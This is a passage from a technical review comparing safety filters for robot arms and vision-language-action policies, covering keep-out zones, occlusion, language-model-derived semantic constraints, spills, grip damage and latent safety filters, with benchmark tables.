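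At each step, the program adds up the head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't automatically score highest. The object with the highest score becomes the target if its lead over the next object is large enough. Otherwise, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. The program updates the position of each object's ellipsoid but keeps its original shape. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the arm stops.

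Reading the attention takes only 0.8 ms. The whole process, including object tracking, takes 49 ms, just under the 50 ms between commands.

Park and colleagues compared their method with a filter that received the obstacle's true outline at the start and never updated it. They also added scenes in which the obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. This table averages their results over the four suites:

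| Filter | Collision-free, stationary (%) | Safe success, stationary (%) | Collision-free, moving (%) | Safe success, moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Fixed obstacle | 79.2 | 59.4 | 29.3 | 25.5 |
| Attention-guided | 72.6 | 56.8 | 73.1 | 55.8 |

The attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the fixed filter when the obstacle was stationary and far better when it moved. The fixed filter kept protecting the obstacle's original position, so much of the difference probably came from tracking the obstacle rather than from using attention. Agarwal's filter tracks a moving obstacle without using the policy's attention. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS.

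Attention may also be least reliable when the policy is already performing poorly. In 80 episodes of Long tasks, Park and colleagues found that weak early attention to the target predicted failure well. On the Long tasks with stationary obstacles, their filter reduced average task success from 52.8% to 42.0%.

### Correcting the actions while the policy generates them

AEGIS changes an action after the policy has produced it. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) makes corrections earlier, while the policy is still generating the action. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, starting with random numbers for a chunk of ten actions and refining them in ten rounds.

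After each round, the program adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each action, then checks the barrier condition at all ten positions. If any position breaks the condition, the program finds the smallest change to the chunk that fixes it. The policy refines the corrected chunk in the next round, so it can adjust the rest of the motion to fit the correction.

The method looks half a second ahead, which is 10 commands at 20 commands a second. A cup moving towards the laptop at 0.3 m/s would travel 0.15 m in that time, while a filter like AEGIS, with α = 10, would start to slow the cup only when it was 0.03 m from the laptop. The earlier warning gives the robot more room to go round the laptop.

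On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues report 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success. On the Long tasks, task success was 76.75%, compared with 43.75% for the position-only version of AEGIS. This gap is consistent with earlier corrections keeping the policy closer to its training data, but the comparison has two problems.

First, English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from cameras. Exact geometry reduced collisions by 9 percentage points in Agarwal's gripper-only test, so this difference could explain all of English and colleagues' 5-point advantage in collision avoidance. However, they represented obstacles as spheres, which loses some of the benefit of exact information.

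Second, the time limits seem to differ. Hu and colleagues stopped Object tasks after 300 steps, but episodes in two of English and colleagues' Object scenarios averaged 399 and 484 steps, so their limit must have been higher. The extra time could have raised their robot's success rate. English and colleagues attribute the long episodes mainly to the policy producing neutral actions when its inputs contained little information.

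### Comparing the filters

All the filters in this table used π0.5 and stationary SafeLIBERO obstacles:

| Filter | Parts protected | What it corrects | Source of obstacle positions | Collision-free (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, full actions | Gripper | Position and rotation | Cameras | 68.9 | 67.5 | Not reported |
| AEGIS, position only | Gripper | Position | Cameras | 77.9 | 68.1 | Not reported |
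| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Position and rotation | Cameras | 72.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| English and colleagues | Gripper | Position | Simulator | 82.8 | 81.6 | Not reported |
| Agarwal, without tracking | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Position and rotation | Cameras | 74.8 | 61.6 | 52.9 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Joint speeds | Noise-free simulated sensing, with true labels | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

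The attention-guided filter is closest in set-up to AEGIS with full actions, and its results are only slightly better. For flow-matching guidance, the fairer comparison is the position-only version of AEGIS. The studies also count collisions differently. Park and colleagues count contact with any object other than the target, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts that the simulator reports when the visible objects haven't touched. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence about which filter is better.

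The studies report three safe success rates, all between 52% and 57%, although the collision rates differ by a factor of three. Preventing more collisions hasn't led to many more safely completed tasks.

Tests on real arms are much smaller. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with a filter and 16 without on an SO-101 arm, while someone moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

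### Filtering or retraining?

Hu and colleagues argue that retraining takes too much computation and requires safe robot data, which is expensive to collect. With a filter, a designer can add a new keep-out zone immediately. Wilkinson and colleagues, citing Cui and colleagues, add that safety learned from demonstrations gets worse when the layout changes or the obstacles have unfamiliar shapes.

Retraining can take little computation if it changes only a small part of the network. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports that one such run on π0.5 took 53 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor. That run trained the policy to prefer some recorded behaviour over other behaviour. A run of ordinary imitation learning on selected episodes took about 2.4 hours. Neither figure includes the time to collect the episodes.

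*SafeDojo* compares filtering with retraining on SafeLIBERO. Every method started from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action policy, which the researchers had already trained on collision-free demonstrations. They then added the AEGIS filter or trained the policy further with SafeVLA's cost-budget method or their own. These are the averages for Level I, where the obstacle is near the target:

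| Method | Collision-free (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.9 | 52.1 | 39.0 |
| With AEGIS | 81.5 | 32.4 | 28.5 |
| After SafeVLA training | 71.3 | 54.3 | 45.0 |
| After SafeDojo training | 72.8 | 64.5 | 53.3 |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but finished the fewest tasks. On the Long tasks, it reduced success from 45% to 13%. The starting policy already avoided obstacles in most episodes, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent than in Hu and colleagues' tests with π0.5. Its corrections could still disrupt the task.

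Level I favours retraining because the policies had trained with obstacles in the same kinds of places. But the filter also came last at Level II, where the obstacles were in new places. Safe success was 30.5% with AEGIS, 43.4% for the starting policy and 49.5% for SafeVLA. This suggests that the learned behaviour carried over to new positions, although Level II doesn't test completely different objects or rooms.

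The researchers also ran 50 trials per method on real Franka arms. AEGIS raised safe success from 10% to 16%, while SafeVLA training reached 36% and SafeDojo training 70%. The researchers developed one of the competing methods, and the one filter they tested protects only the gripper. The results don't show how retraining would compare with a filter that protects the whole arm or one that corrects a complete chunk.

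The choice also depends on how much damage a collision would do. If the robot can retry an unfinished task but a spill would destroy the laptop, the lower collision rate may matter more than safe success. A designer who marks the laptop's box by hand removes the errors in naming and locating it, which caused many of the filters' collisions.

Training a policy with a safety cost and then adding a filter might reduce the conflict between safety and task success. A policy that has learned to keep clear of obstacles should need fewer corrections, and the filter could catch some of its remaining mistakes. None of these studies tested this combination.

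## What if the forbidden regions are not given in advance?

A keep-out zone can be missing for two reasons. The cameras may not have seen an obstacle, such as a mug behind the laptop's screen. Or they may see the whole table, but a region of empty space is hazardous only because of what the arm is carrying, such as the air above the keyboard when the arm carries water through it. Another camera could reveal the mug but wouldn't help with the water, because the robot would still need to know what water does to a laptop.

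### Treating unseen space as free or occupied

A depth camera measures only the first surface along each line of sight. If the camera is 0.75 m above the table and 1 m in front of the laptop's 0.25 m high screen, the screen hides the first 0.5 m of table behind it.

A program can treat that space as free or as occupied. If the program treats it as free, the arm can use the whole workspace but may hit the mug. If the program treats it as occupied, the arm can't hit a stationary hidden object, but it can't reach behind the screen until a camera has looked there. The arm must also be able to stop before the edge of the space it has seen. With 0.05 m of seen space ahead and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it can move at no more than about 0.45 m/s, even with no reaction time. Derajić makes the general point that a robot's ability to avoid a collision depends on its sensing range as well as its clearance.

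*Robot Active Neural Sensing and Planning in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2022) describes an arm with a camera in its hand that may not enter unobserved space. The method is slow. *Reactive Exploration of Unknown Environments for Redundant Robots using Virtual Model Control* (Canzolino, Faris and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needed more than two minutes of planning for an average of four camera views.

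A robot arm can open up more of its workspace by looking around first. In *COMPASS* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025), a Franka arm with a wrist camera searches a cramped space for an object. It first scans the space around its base by turning its wrist while keeping its base and shoulder joints still. In the hardest simulated scenes, this scan raised the share of successful motion-planning attempts from 54.7% to 61.2%, and the share of trials in which the arm found its target from 68.3% to 94.1%. The final grasping motion must stay within space mapped as free. On a real arm, the method succeeded in 80% of trials but took an average of 160 seconds to find the target.

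By contrast, Canzolino and colleagues' Franka arm heads straight for a point in unseen space, and virtual springs push it away only from the obstacles it has mapped so far. In ten two-minute tests on a three-tier shelf containing boxes, the arm mapped 92.5% of the space on average and hit nothing. However, it was stationary about 41% of the time, often because the pull towards the target balanced the push from the obstacles.

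Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The arm's camera also pointed towards its target, so the camera usually detected obstacles ahead before the arm reached them. A fixed camera would not provide this protection. Canzolino and colleagues chose settings that favoured nearby targets to reduce the risk of collisions in unknown space, and warn that other settings may lead to collisions.

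Tests with simulated drones suggest that treating unseen space as free can increase collisions. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested drones flying through forests at up to 9 m/s. Drones using a map that counted unseen space as free reached more goals than those using the paper's own method, but they collided in 5.9% of runs, compared with 0.4%. The treatment of unseen space may explain only part of the gap, because the two methods also differed in resolution and in how much of the forest they stored. An arm moves much more slowly and has more time to react.

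*UniManip* (2026) describes a compromise for arms that closes off all the space directly below any occupied voxel. This keeps the gripper out of the hidden space under a basket's rim, for example. But it also closes the space under a shelf, even if that space is empty, and it doesn't protect a mug behind the laptop. The planner requires a further 0.05 m of clearance, which closes any gap less than 0.10 m wide.

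### Predicting hidden obstacles

A robot can also estimate what the unseen space contains. Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev (2025) tested this in *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* on a UR10e arm that worked without vision. The arm had to reach a valve behind pipes under a sink or an object at the back of a cluttered shelf. It moved until its joint torques indicated contact, then backed away and planned a new path.

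When the arm assumed that all untouched space was free, it needed an average of 11.0 rounds of planning and movement under the sink and 12.6 at the shelf. Every round except the last normally ends in a contact, so the arm averaged ten or more contacts per task. The researchers then added a neural network that predicts the rest of an obstacle from a few contacts. If the arm touches a pipe at one point, for example, the pipe probably runs across the whole cabinet. With the network, the arm needed an average of 3.8 rounds under the sink and 4.1 at the shelf. Total time fell from 360 to 176 seconds under the sink and from 408 to 138 seconds at the shelf.

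The planner treated these predictions as a cost but didn't forbid the predicted regions. In simulation, it solved all the sink problems and 94% of the shelf problems. When Saleem and colleagues instead blocked every voxel with a predicted probability of occupancy above 0.8, and relied on the predicted map alone, success fell to 82% on the sink problems and 89% on the shelf problems. Some predicted obstacles did not exist but blocked the only route to the target. A soft cost works well for pipes that can withstand a gentle touch, but would be riskier around wine glasses.

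Cameras give a network more information, as in Lee and colleagues' tool-aware arm. In *PartialBiGrasp* (2026), a network predicts hidden surfaces near a planned grasp. Given one occupied and one empty point in unobserved space, it rates the occupied point as more likely to be occupied about 89% of the time. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a planner that reconstructs hidden objects and predicts which ones the robot should move to reach its target.

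### Widening the margin

A larger margin can compensate for errors in an obstacle's measured position, which caused many of the collisions that AEGIS failed to prevent. With a margin of 0.05 m, the laptop's keep-out box covers 0.40 by 0.40 m of the table. Adding 0.03 m for camera error expands it to 0.46 by 0.46 m, about a third more area. But a wider margin around known objects does not protect a mug that is missing from the map.

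If hidden objects can move, the robot needs a margin around the edge of the unseen space itself. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a barrier filter that predicts the whole region a hidden object could reach after it emerges, then enlarges that region to allow for the sizes of the robot and the object, sensing errors and any extra clearance. Its guarantee covers only the predicted movements.

Suppose a hand could come out from behind the laptop's screen at 1.6 m/s. As in the earlier UR5 example, it could travel 0.37 m before the arm stopped. The arm would have to stay at least that far from the edge of the screen, or move slowly enough to stop sooner. Keeping that distance could rule out much of a small table.

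### Updating the map while the arm moves

Updating the distance field during motion lets an arm respond to objects that appear or move, but the delay between updates limits how quickly it can respond. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes an arm on a four-legged robot that receives a new distance field twice a second, with voxels 5 cm wide. A hand moving at 0.8 m/s travels 0.40 m between updates.

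Newer software is much faster. NUDGE, the method in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026), prepares its distance field from one depth image in an average of 3.32 ms, compared with 907 ms for an earlier method. The same hand would move 3 mm in 3.32 ms and 0.73 m in 907 ms. Getting the depth images can still be the bottleneck. Sundaralingam and colleagues' depth-estimating network limited them to 15 images a second.

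*SyncTwin* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a Franka arm with one camera avoided boxes while moving back and forth between two points. Each trial scored 1 if the arm touched nothing, 0.8 if it touched the box lightly without moving it, and 0 otherwise. With the voxel-mapping library nvblox, the arm scored 50% when the boxes rotated in place and 37% when they moved into its path. Small boxes returned too few depth readings, the program classified low ones as part of the table, and large ones extended beyond the camera's view.

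SyncTwin tracks each object separately. If it has a stored 3D model of the object, it uses the model to fill in the sides that the camera can't see. Each score below comes from 80 trials:

| Movement of the box | Score with no stored model (%) | Score with a stored model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating in place | 85.5 | 93.5 |
| Entering the path at 0.2 m/s | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| Entering the path at 0.5 m/s | 35.8 | 44.5 |

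Stored models helped in every condition, but the box's speed mattered more. Huang and colleagues attribute most collisions at 0.5 m/s to delays in perception and movement, and to a planner that doesn't predict where the box is going. Updating the scene with a new object took about 0.185 seconds, during which the box moved 9 cm. The planner ran ten times a second, so the box could move another 5 cm before the next plan.

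A method that intervenes too often can keep the robot from finishing its task. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* compares NUDGE with RAIL, which intervenes more. Of RAIL's 200 simulated episodes, 113 ended when it ran out of attempts to find a safe backup motion, and another 76 reached the time limit. Some scenes may have had no collision-free solution.

### A filter for water and sponges

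Even if a robot could see every object, it would still need to know not to carry water above a laptop. A restriction like this, which follows from what the objects are, is a semantic constraint. The region it forbids depends on what the robot is holding, so the robot may be allowed to carry a dry sponge over the laptop but not a cup of water.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that works out these constraints automatically:

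1. A camera records 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene. The program separates the objects, represents each as a cloud of points and gives it a label from a fixed list of categories.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object and a description of the scene. For each object, it answers whether the held object would be unsafe above it, under it, around it or in any of nine other spatial relationships. It also answers whether the robot should approach the object cautiously and whether it may rotate what it is holding. The program asks each question about spatial relationships several times and takes the majority answer.
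3. If "above the laptop" is unsafe, the program copies the laptop's points and moves the copy above the robot's workspace. The two sets of points mark the bottom and top of a forbidden column.
4. The program fits a smooth shape called a superquadric to both sets of points.
5. A barrier filter keeps the end effector out of that shape. It also prevents collisions and enforces joint limits.

A superquadric can look like anything from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded edges. With coordinates measured from its centre, one of the box-like versions has the formula

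g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴,

where a, b and c are half its size along each axis. The value of g is 1 on the surface and larger outside, so the safety function is h = g − 1.

This h has no units and isn't a clearance. Suppose a and b are 0.15 m and the cup is level with the middle of the column. At 0.05 m from the side, h is 2.2, and at 0.20 m it is 28.6. A designer who wants a 0.05 m margin therefore has to enlarge the shape instead of subtracting 0.05 from h. Because its edges are rounded, a superquadric exactly as wide as the laptop also leaves out the laptop's corners, and covering them takes a half-width of about 0.18 m.

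Caution lowers the arm's maximum approach speed. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues let h fall at a rate of up to h² normally and h²/4 with caution. At 0.05 m from the example column, this allows about 7 cm/s normally and 2 cm/s with caution. The rotation rule reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, but it doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright because it only adds a penalty to the filter's objective.

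### How well the filter worked

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm that a person controlled remotely. For each combination of scene and held object, they compared five movements without a filter, with a filter for collisions and joint limits, and with the full semantic filter. The table gives the average share of time steps that broke any constraint:

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter (%) | Collision filter (%) | Semantic filter (%) |
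|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4 | 65.0 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3 | 49.9 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1 | 30.9 | 0 |

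A collision filter was enough for the sponge, but it let the arm hold the water above the books or laptop much of the time. The researchers counted only violations of the constraints the language model had produced, so the zeros in the last column show that the semantic filter enforced those constraints, but the model may still have missed some hazards.

The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study, people controlling the robot completed 132 bottle transfers an hour with no violations when the filter was on, compared with 120 an hour and constraint violations 5% of the time when it was off. Only the robot moved anything in these scenes, so the tests don't show what happens if someone moves the laptop after the robot has mapped it.

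### A risk field that a shelf can block

The forbidden column extends through anything above the laptop. If a shelf covers the laptop, water spilled on the shelf may never reach the laptop, but the filter still forbids the space above the shelf. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) address this in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* with a graded cost that accounts for barriers.

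For each pair of held object and scene object, a language model supplies six weights between 0 and 1. They rate the danger of holding the first object above, below or on each of the four sides of the second. For a cup of water and a laptop, the weight for "above" should be close to 1. If the cup is diagonally above the laptop, the program blends the weights for the relevant directions. The model also supplies a distance σ, which sets how quickly the risk fades as the objects get farther apart.

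The program then calculates two distances from the laptop to the cup. One is a straight line, and the other is the shortest path through free space, d. Their ratio, A, is 1 if nothing is in the way and smaller if the free path has to go around a barrier. The risk is

V = φ(A·w) · exp(−d²/(2σ²)), with φ(u) = 50u + 999,950u²⁰⁰,

where w is the blended weight. The large power makes φ rise steeply near 1, so the most dangerous positions are almost forbidden. The program adds up the risks from all the objects in the scene.

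Lee, Guo and Kavraki calculated how a small table standing over a laptop affects the risk. The cup was 0.23 m from the laptop, with a weight of 0.99999 and a σ of 0.15 m. Without the table, the risk was about 308,000. With the table, the free path was 0.395 m long, and this longer distance alone reduced the risk to about 31,000. Including the ratio A (0.58) reduced it to 0.9.

Because the function is steep, a small barrier can also remove almost all the calculated risk. A 5% detour cuts φ from about 998,000 to about 105. A strip 0.11 m wide, halfway between the cup and the laptop, would force this detour if the cup were directly above the strip's centre. That strip is narrower than the sphere around the gripper and cup in the laptop scene, so spilled water could easily miss it. The calculation also ignores what a barrier is made of. A wire rack with openings smaller than a voxel may look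 solid on the map, but water would run through it.

### Lower risk and longer paths

Lee, Guo and Kavraki used the field as a cost in a planner similar to CHOMP and compared it with a planner that only avoided collisions. A simulated Panda arm carried a wine glass through a group of fragile objects, water near a laptop and a banana near a hot stove. The researchers scored each path with a separate risk field that people had defined and the planner could not use:

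| Scene | Mean path risk, collision-only | Mean path risk, with field | Highest risk, collision-only | Highest risk, with field | Path length, collision-only (m) | Path length, with field (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.850 | 0.153 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| Laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.999 | 0.691 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 0.361 | 0.083 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

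The arm avoided nearly all the risk around the fragile objects, but its path almost doubled in length. The laptop result was much weaker. Mean risk fell by 30%, but the path was 34% longer, so mean risk multiplied by path length fell by only about 6%, from 0.39 without the field to 0.37 with it. The fall in the highest risk, from 0.999 to 0.691, is better evidence of an improvement, because the arm no longer passed directly over the laptop. Lee, Guo and Kavraki explain that the human-defined risk region extended well beyond the laptop, so even the detour crossed part of it.

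The static scenes came from OopsieVerse, a household simulator that models damage. The simulator supplied the objects' positions and the researchers labelled the objects by hand, so the planning results don't reflect errors in detecting or naming objects.

Separate tests suggest the method is fast enough for many tabletop tasks. Building a field for 20 objects with 2 cm voxels took 57 ms. A new pair of objects needed a query to a remote language model, which took about 2.1 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel more than half a metre in that time, so the robot should get the answer before it starts to move.

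### When the model omits a hazard

If the language model doesn't list water above a laptop as unsafe, there is no forbidden column above the laptop. The semantic filter leaves the policy's action unchanged, and the risk field is zero if all six weights are zero. A training cost based on the same list would also be zero. The robot would still avoid hitting the laptop, but nothing would stop it from carrying the water over the keyboard.

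How a program asks about hazards strongly affects how many the model omits. Of more than 50 known constraints, Brunke and colleagues found 78% by asking for the full list at once and 99% by asking about each one separately. Asking separately also produced fewer false alarms, but 40% of the resulting constraints were still unnecessary, and each unnecessary zone reduces the usable workspace.

The 99% figure probably overstates performance in new homes, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their test data. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may miss fewer hazards.

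Lee, Guo and Kavraki tested three newer models on 30 pairs of objects, half of them risky according to human ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the ratings on 27 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini on 28 and Qwen3-235B-A22B on 29. All three were wrong about the same pair, in which the held object and the scene object had swapped roles, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

Such an error can also repeat, because the risk-field program stores the answer for each pair of objects and reuses it. If the stored answer for water and a laptop is wrong, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could carry water over the laptop 100 times.

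A more cautious voting rule would forbid a region if any answer called it unsafe. Suppose a model recognises a hazard 78% of the time, and its errors are independent. With three answers, the majority rule would catch the hazard 88% of the time and the cautious rule 99%. But if the model also calls a safe region unsafe 10% of the time, the cautious rule would wrongly forbid 27% of safe regions, compared with 3% for the majority rule. Errors from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

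A robot's vision system can miss or mislabel a hazard before the language model is asked anything. Lee, Guo and Kavraki tested three programs that separate objects in an image. The slowest detected 29 of 31 objects, while the fastest detected all 31 but added false objects in every scene. Brunke and colleagues' system gives any object outside its fixed list of categories the closest label, so it might label an external hard drive as a box and fail to protect it from water.

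A designer who already knows about the laptop can mark the space above it by hand and let the language model add zones but not remove them. The arm would then have to carry even a dry sponge around the laptop, unless the designer specified which held objects the zone applies to.

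## Which harms cannot be described as entering a region?

A keep-out zone above the laptop stops the arm from carrying water there, but the arm can still spill water beside the zone, and the water can run across the table to the laptop. The arm can also crush an egg it was supposed to pick up, or nudge a bottle that falls a second later. These harms depend on speed, force or what is in the cup, as well as on where the arm is.

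### The same path with different results

When a cup speeds up or brakes, the water in it tilts. At a steady acceleration a, the water rises at one side by about R·a/g, where R is the cup's radius and g is 9.81 m/s². Sloshing can push it higher. For a cup with a radius of 0.04 m, the steady rise gives these results:

| Braking (m/s²) | Rise at the side (mm) | Water 10 mm below the rim | Water 5 mm below the rim |
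|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | No spill | No spill |
| 2 | 8.2 | No spill | Spill |

The arm can follow the same path in all four cases. If that path stays outside the laptop's margin, every distance cost is zero. If it enters the margin, a cost added at each time step usually totals less for a faster arm, even though that arm has to brake harder and is more likely to spill.

A limit on acceleration would separate the two rows of the table but not the last two columns, because the arm makes the same movement with both cups. A limit strict enough for the fullest cup would slow the arm down with every cup.

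Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a case like this on a real Franka arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, so the camera images showed a spill only once it had started. The researchers trained one model to predict spills from camera images alone and another to predict them from camera images and a touch sensor on the finger. They then ran 50 trials with a filled bottle. The camera-only model had given a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the short motions that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so once.

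The researchers then made both models more cautious, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. In new trials, both let the arm spill from a filled bottle 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed 60% of the motions and the camera-only model allowed 18%. Extra caution made up for the camera-only model's lack of touch information, but caused it to block most of the harmless motions.

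### Harm that comes later or somewhere else

Suppose the arm pushes a cereal box along a shelf and the box pushes a wine glass off the end. If the arm never comes near the glass, a cost based on the distance between them stays at zero. A cost for touching the box is the same whether or not the glass falls.

Some harms depend on the order of events. A gripper contaminates salad if it handles raw chicken first, but not if it handles the salad first, even though it visits the same places in both cases. *SafeManip* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks simulated runs for contamination, objects released too early and steps done in the wrong order. Its rules use temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. To apply such a rule, a program has to keep a record of what the robot has already done.

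### When the task requires contact

The distance between a robot's fingers and an egg reaches zero when they touch, and if the egg is modeled as rigid, the distance stays at zero however hard the fingers squeeze. Because the robot must touch the egg to grip it, the designer has to exempt the egg from the distance cost, which then has no effect on how hard the robot grips it.

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, measured how often this kind of damage might occur. Standard simulators treat objects as rigid, so an egg can't break. For each grasp in a simulated run, the researchers therefore calculated the smallest force that would damage the object, using its shape, its material and the points where the fingers pressed. They compared this with the force the gripper had applied. These are the averages for ten vision-language-action policies in the simulator SimplerEnv:

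| Object | Task success (%) | Success without predicted damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0 | 0.8 |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Boiled potato | 60.0 | 0.8 |
| Strawberry | 55.0 | 9.2 |
| Paper cup | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Portion cup | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Average | 48.3 | 13.5 |

The researchers haven't checked these damage predictions against experiments with real robots, and the predictions don't cover drops or impacts.

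The policies mostly commanded the gripper to open or close completely, whatever the object. Many training datasets record only "open" or "closed", so a policy trained on them has no examples of a gentle grip. Park, In and colleagues retrained one policy with closing commands suited to each object. Its rate of success without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but its overall success rate fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The retrained policy still never lifted an egg without damaging it.

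A designer could try to express a limit on grip force as a limit on position. Grippers that move towards a commanded opening squeeze harder when that opening is much narrower than the object. A safety cost could penalise commands that are too narrow, but the right limit depends on the object's width, stiffness and strength.

Distance can still help as a robot approaches a contact. *ContactRL* (2025) trained a robot for tasks that require touching a person. With a reward only for reaching the target, the contact force exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. Adding a force term to the reward cut this to 13%, and further adding terms for jerky movement and proximity cut it to 0.2%. These figures don't show how much of the last improvement came from the proximity term.

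Exemptions can also hide violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* doesn't apply its tilt limit when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. In tasks that combine two actions, an exemption needed for one covers the whole run, so the benchmark can miss a dangerous tilt during the other. When a rule does apply, violations can be hard to interpret. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke at least one rule. The rules may be too strict for that task, or all the policies may do it badly.

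### Would a larger state space solve the problem?

One reply is that these harms can be described as entering a region if the state includes more than position. For the cup, the designer could add the acceleration a and the gap b between the water and the rim, and set h = b − R·a/g. For the egg, h could be the breaking force minus the grip force. For the salad, the state would need a yes/no record of whether the gripper has touched raw chicken.

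Reachability and barrier methods work with sets of states, which don't have to be positions, so in principle a keep-out region can be defined over other quantities. But the designer then needs to know which quantities matter, how to measure them, how the robot's actions change them and which values are dangerous, which is much more information than a box around a laptop requires.

Sometimes the extra quantities are easy to get. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries metal objects past charged batteries. An object can cause a short circuit only if it is close to both terminals at once, which depends on its orientation. A region of the object's positions and orientations can describe this hazard, though a fixed box in the workspace generally can't. The filter still needs only distances.

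Cao and colleagues tried a range of margins for both the exact region and ordinary keep-out zones around each terminal, and found almost the same trade-off between task success and danger. The filter's response to an unsafe command mattered more than the choice of region. Holding the arm still reduced task success by about 30 percentage points compared with moving it away, and didn't reduce the danger. A monitor that waited for contact missed most of the dangerous events, because the researchers counted an event as dangerous whenever the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

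Temperature is harder to handle because an ordinary camera doesn't measure it. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its filter was trained with an infrared camera, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when the filter was trained with only a colour camera.

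Another filter took in only colour images but was trained to predict the infrared images. It lifted the pan every time, so it had learned that lifting prevents overheating. However, it acted earlier than the infrared filter and at less consistent temperatures, because it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

### How a latent safety filter works

A designer may not be able to list every quantity that determines whether a bag of sweets will spill. Nakamura and colleagues built a filter that learns a state from camera images instead. It works in five steps:

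1. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers called the latent state.
2. A world model learns from recorded runs to predict the next latent state after each action.
3. People label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to return a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. This number replaces the signed distance to a forbidden region.
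4. A learning algorithm tries out actions inside the world model to estimate V, the lowest future value under the safest actions, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation described earlier. The algorithm also learns a safety policy that chooses the actions with the highest V.
5. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that the next command will lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

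The classifier detects a spill only once it is visible. V can become negative earlier, once the bag's motion makes a spill unavoidable. The latent state for the sweets has about 98,000 numbers, so the algorithm can only approximate V.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. The image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 of 250 cases where the starting point allowed a safe route, and a filter that learned from the car's exact position did so in 246.

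### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

The next test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

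The original policy had learned with a penalty for toppling blocks. The researchers ran it alone, with their filter, and with a filter based on constrained reinforcement learning. The constrained filter used the same world model and classifier, but estimated the risk of a failure and took over when the risk exceeded a set limit. Each method had 50 runs:

| Method | Lifted the block safely (%) | Toppled a red block (%) | Didn't finish (%) |
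|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Constrained filter, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Constrained filter, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

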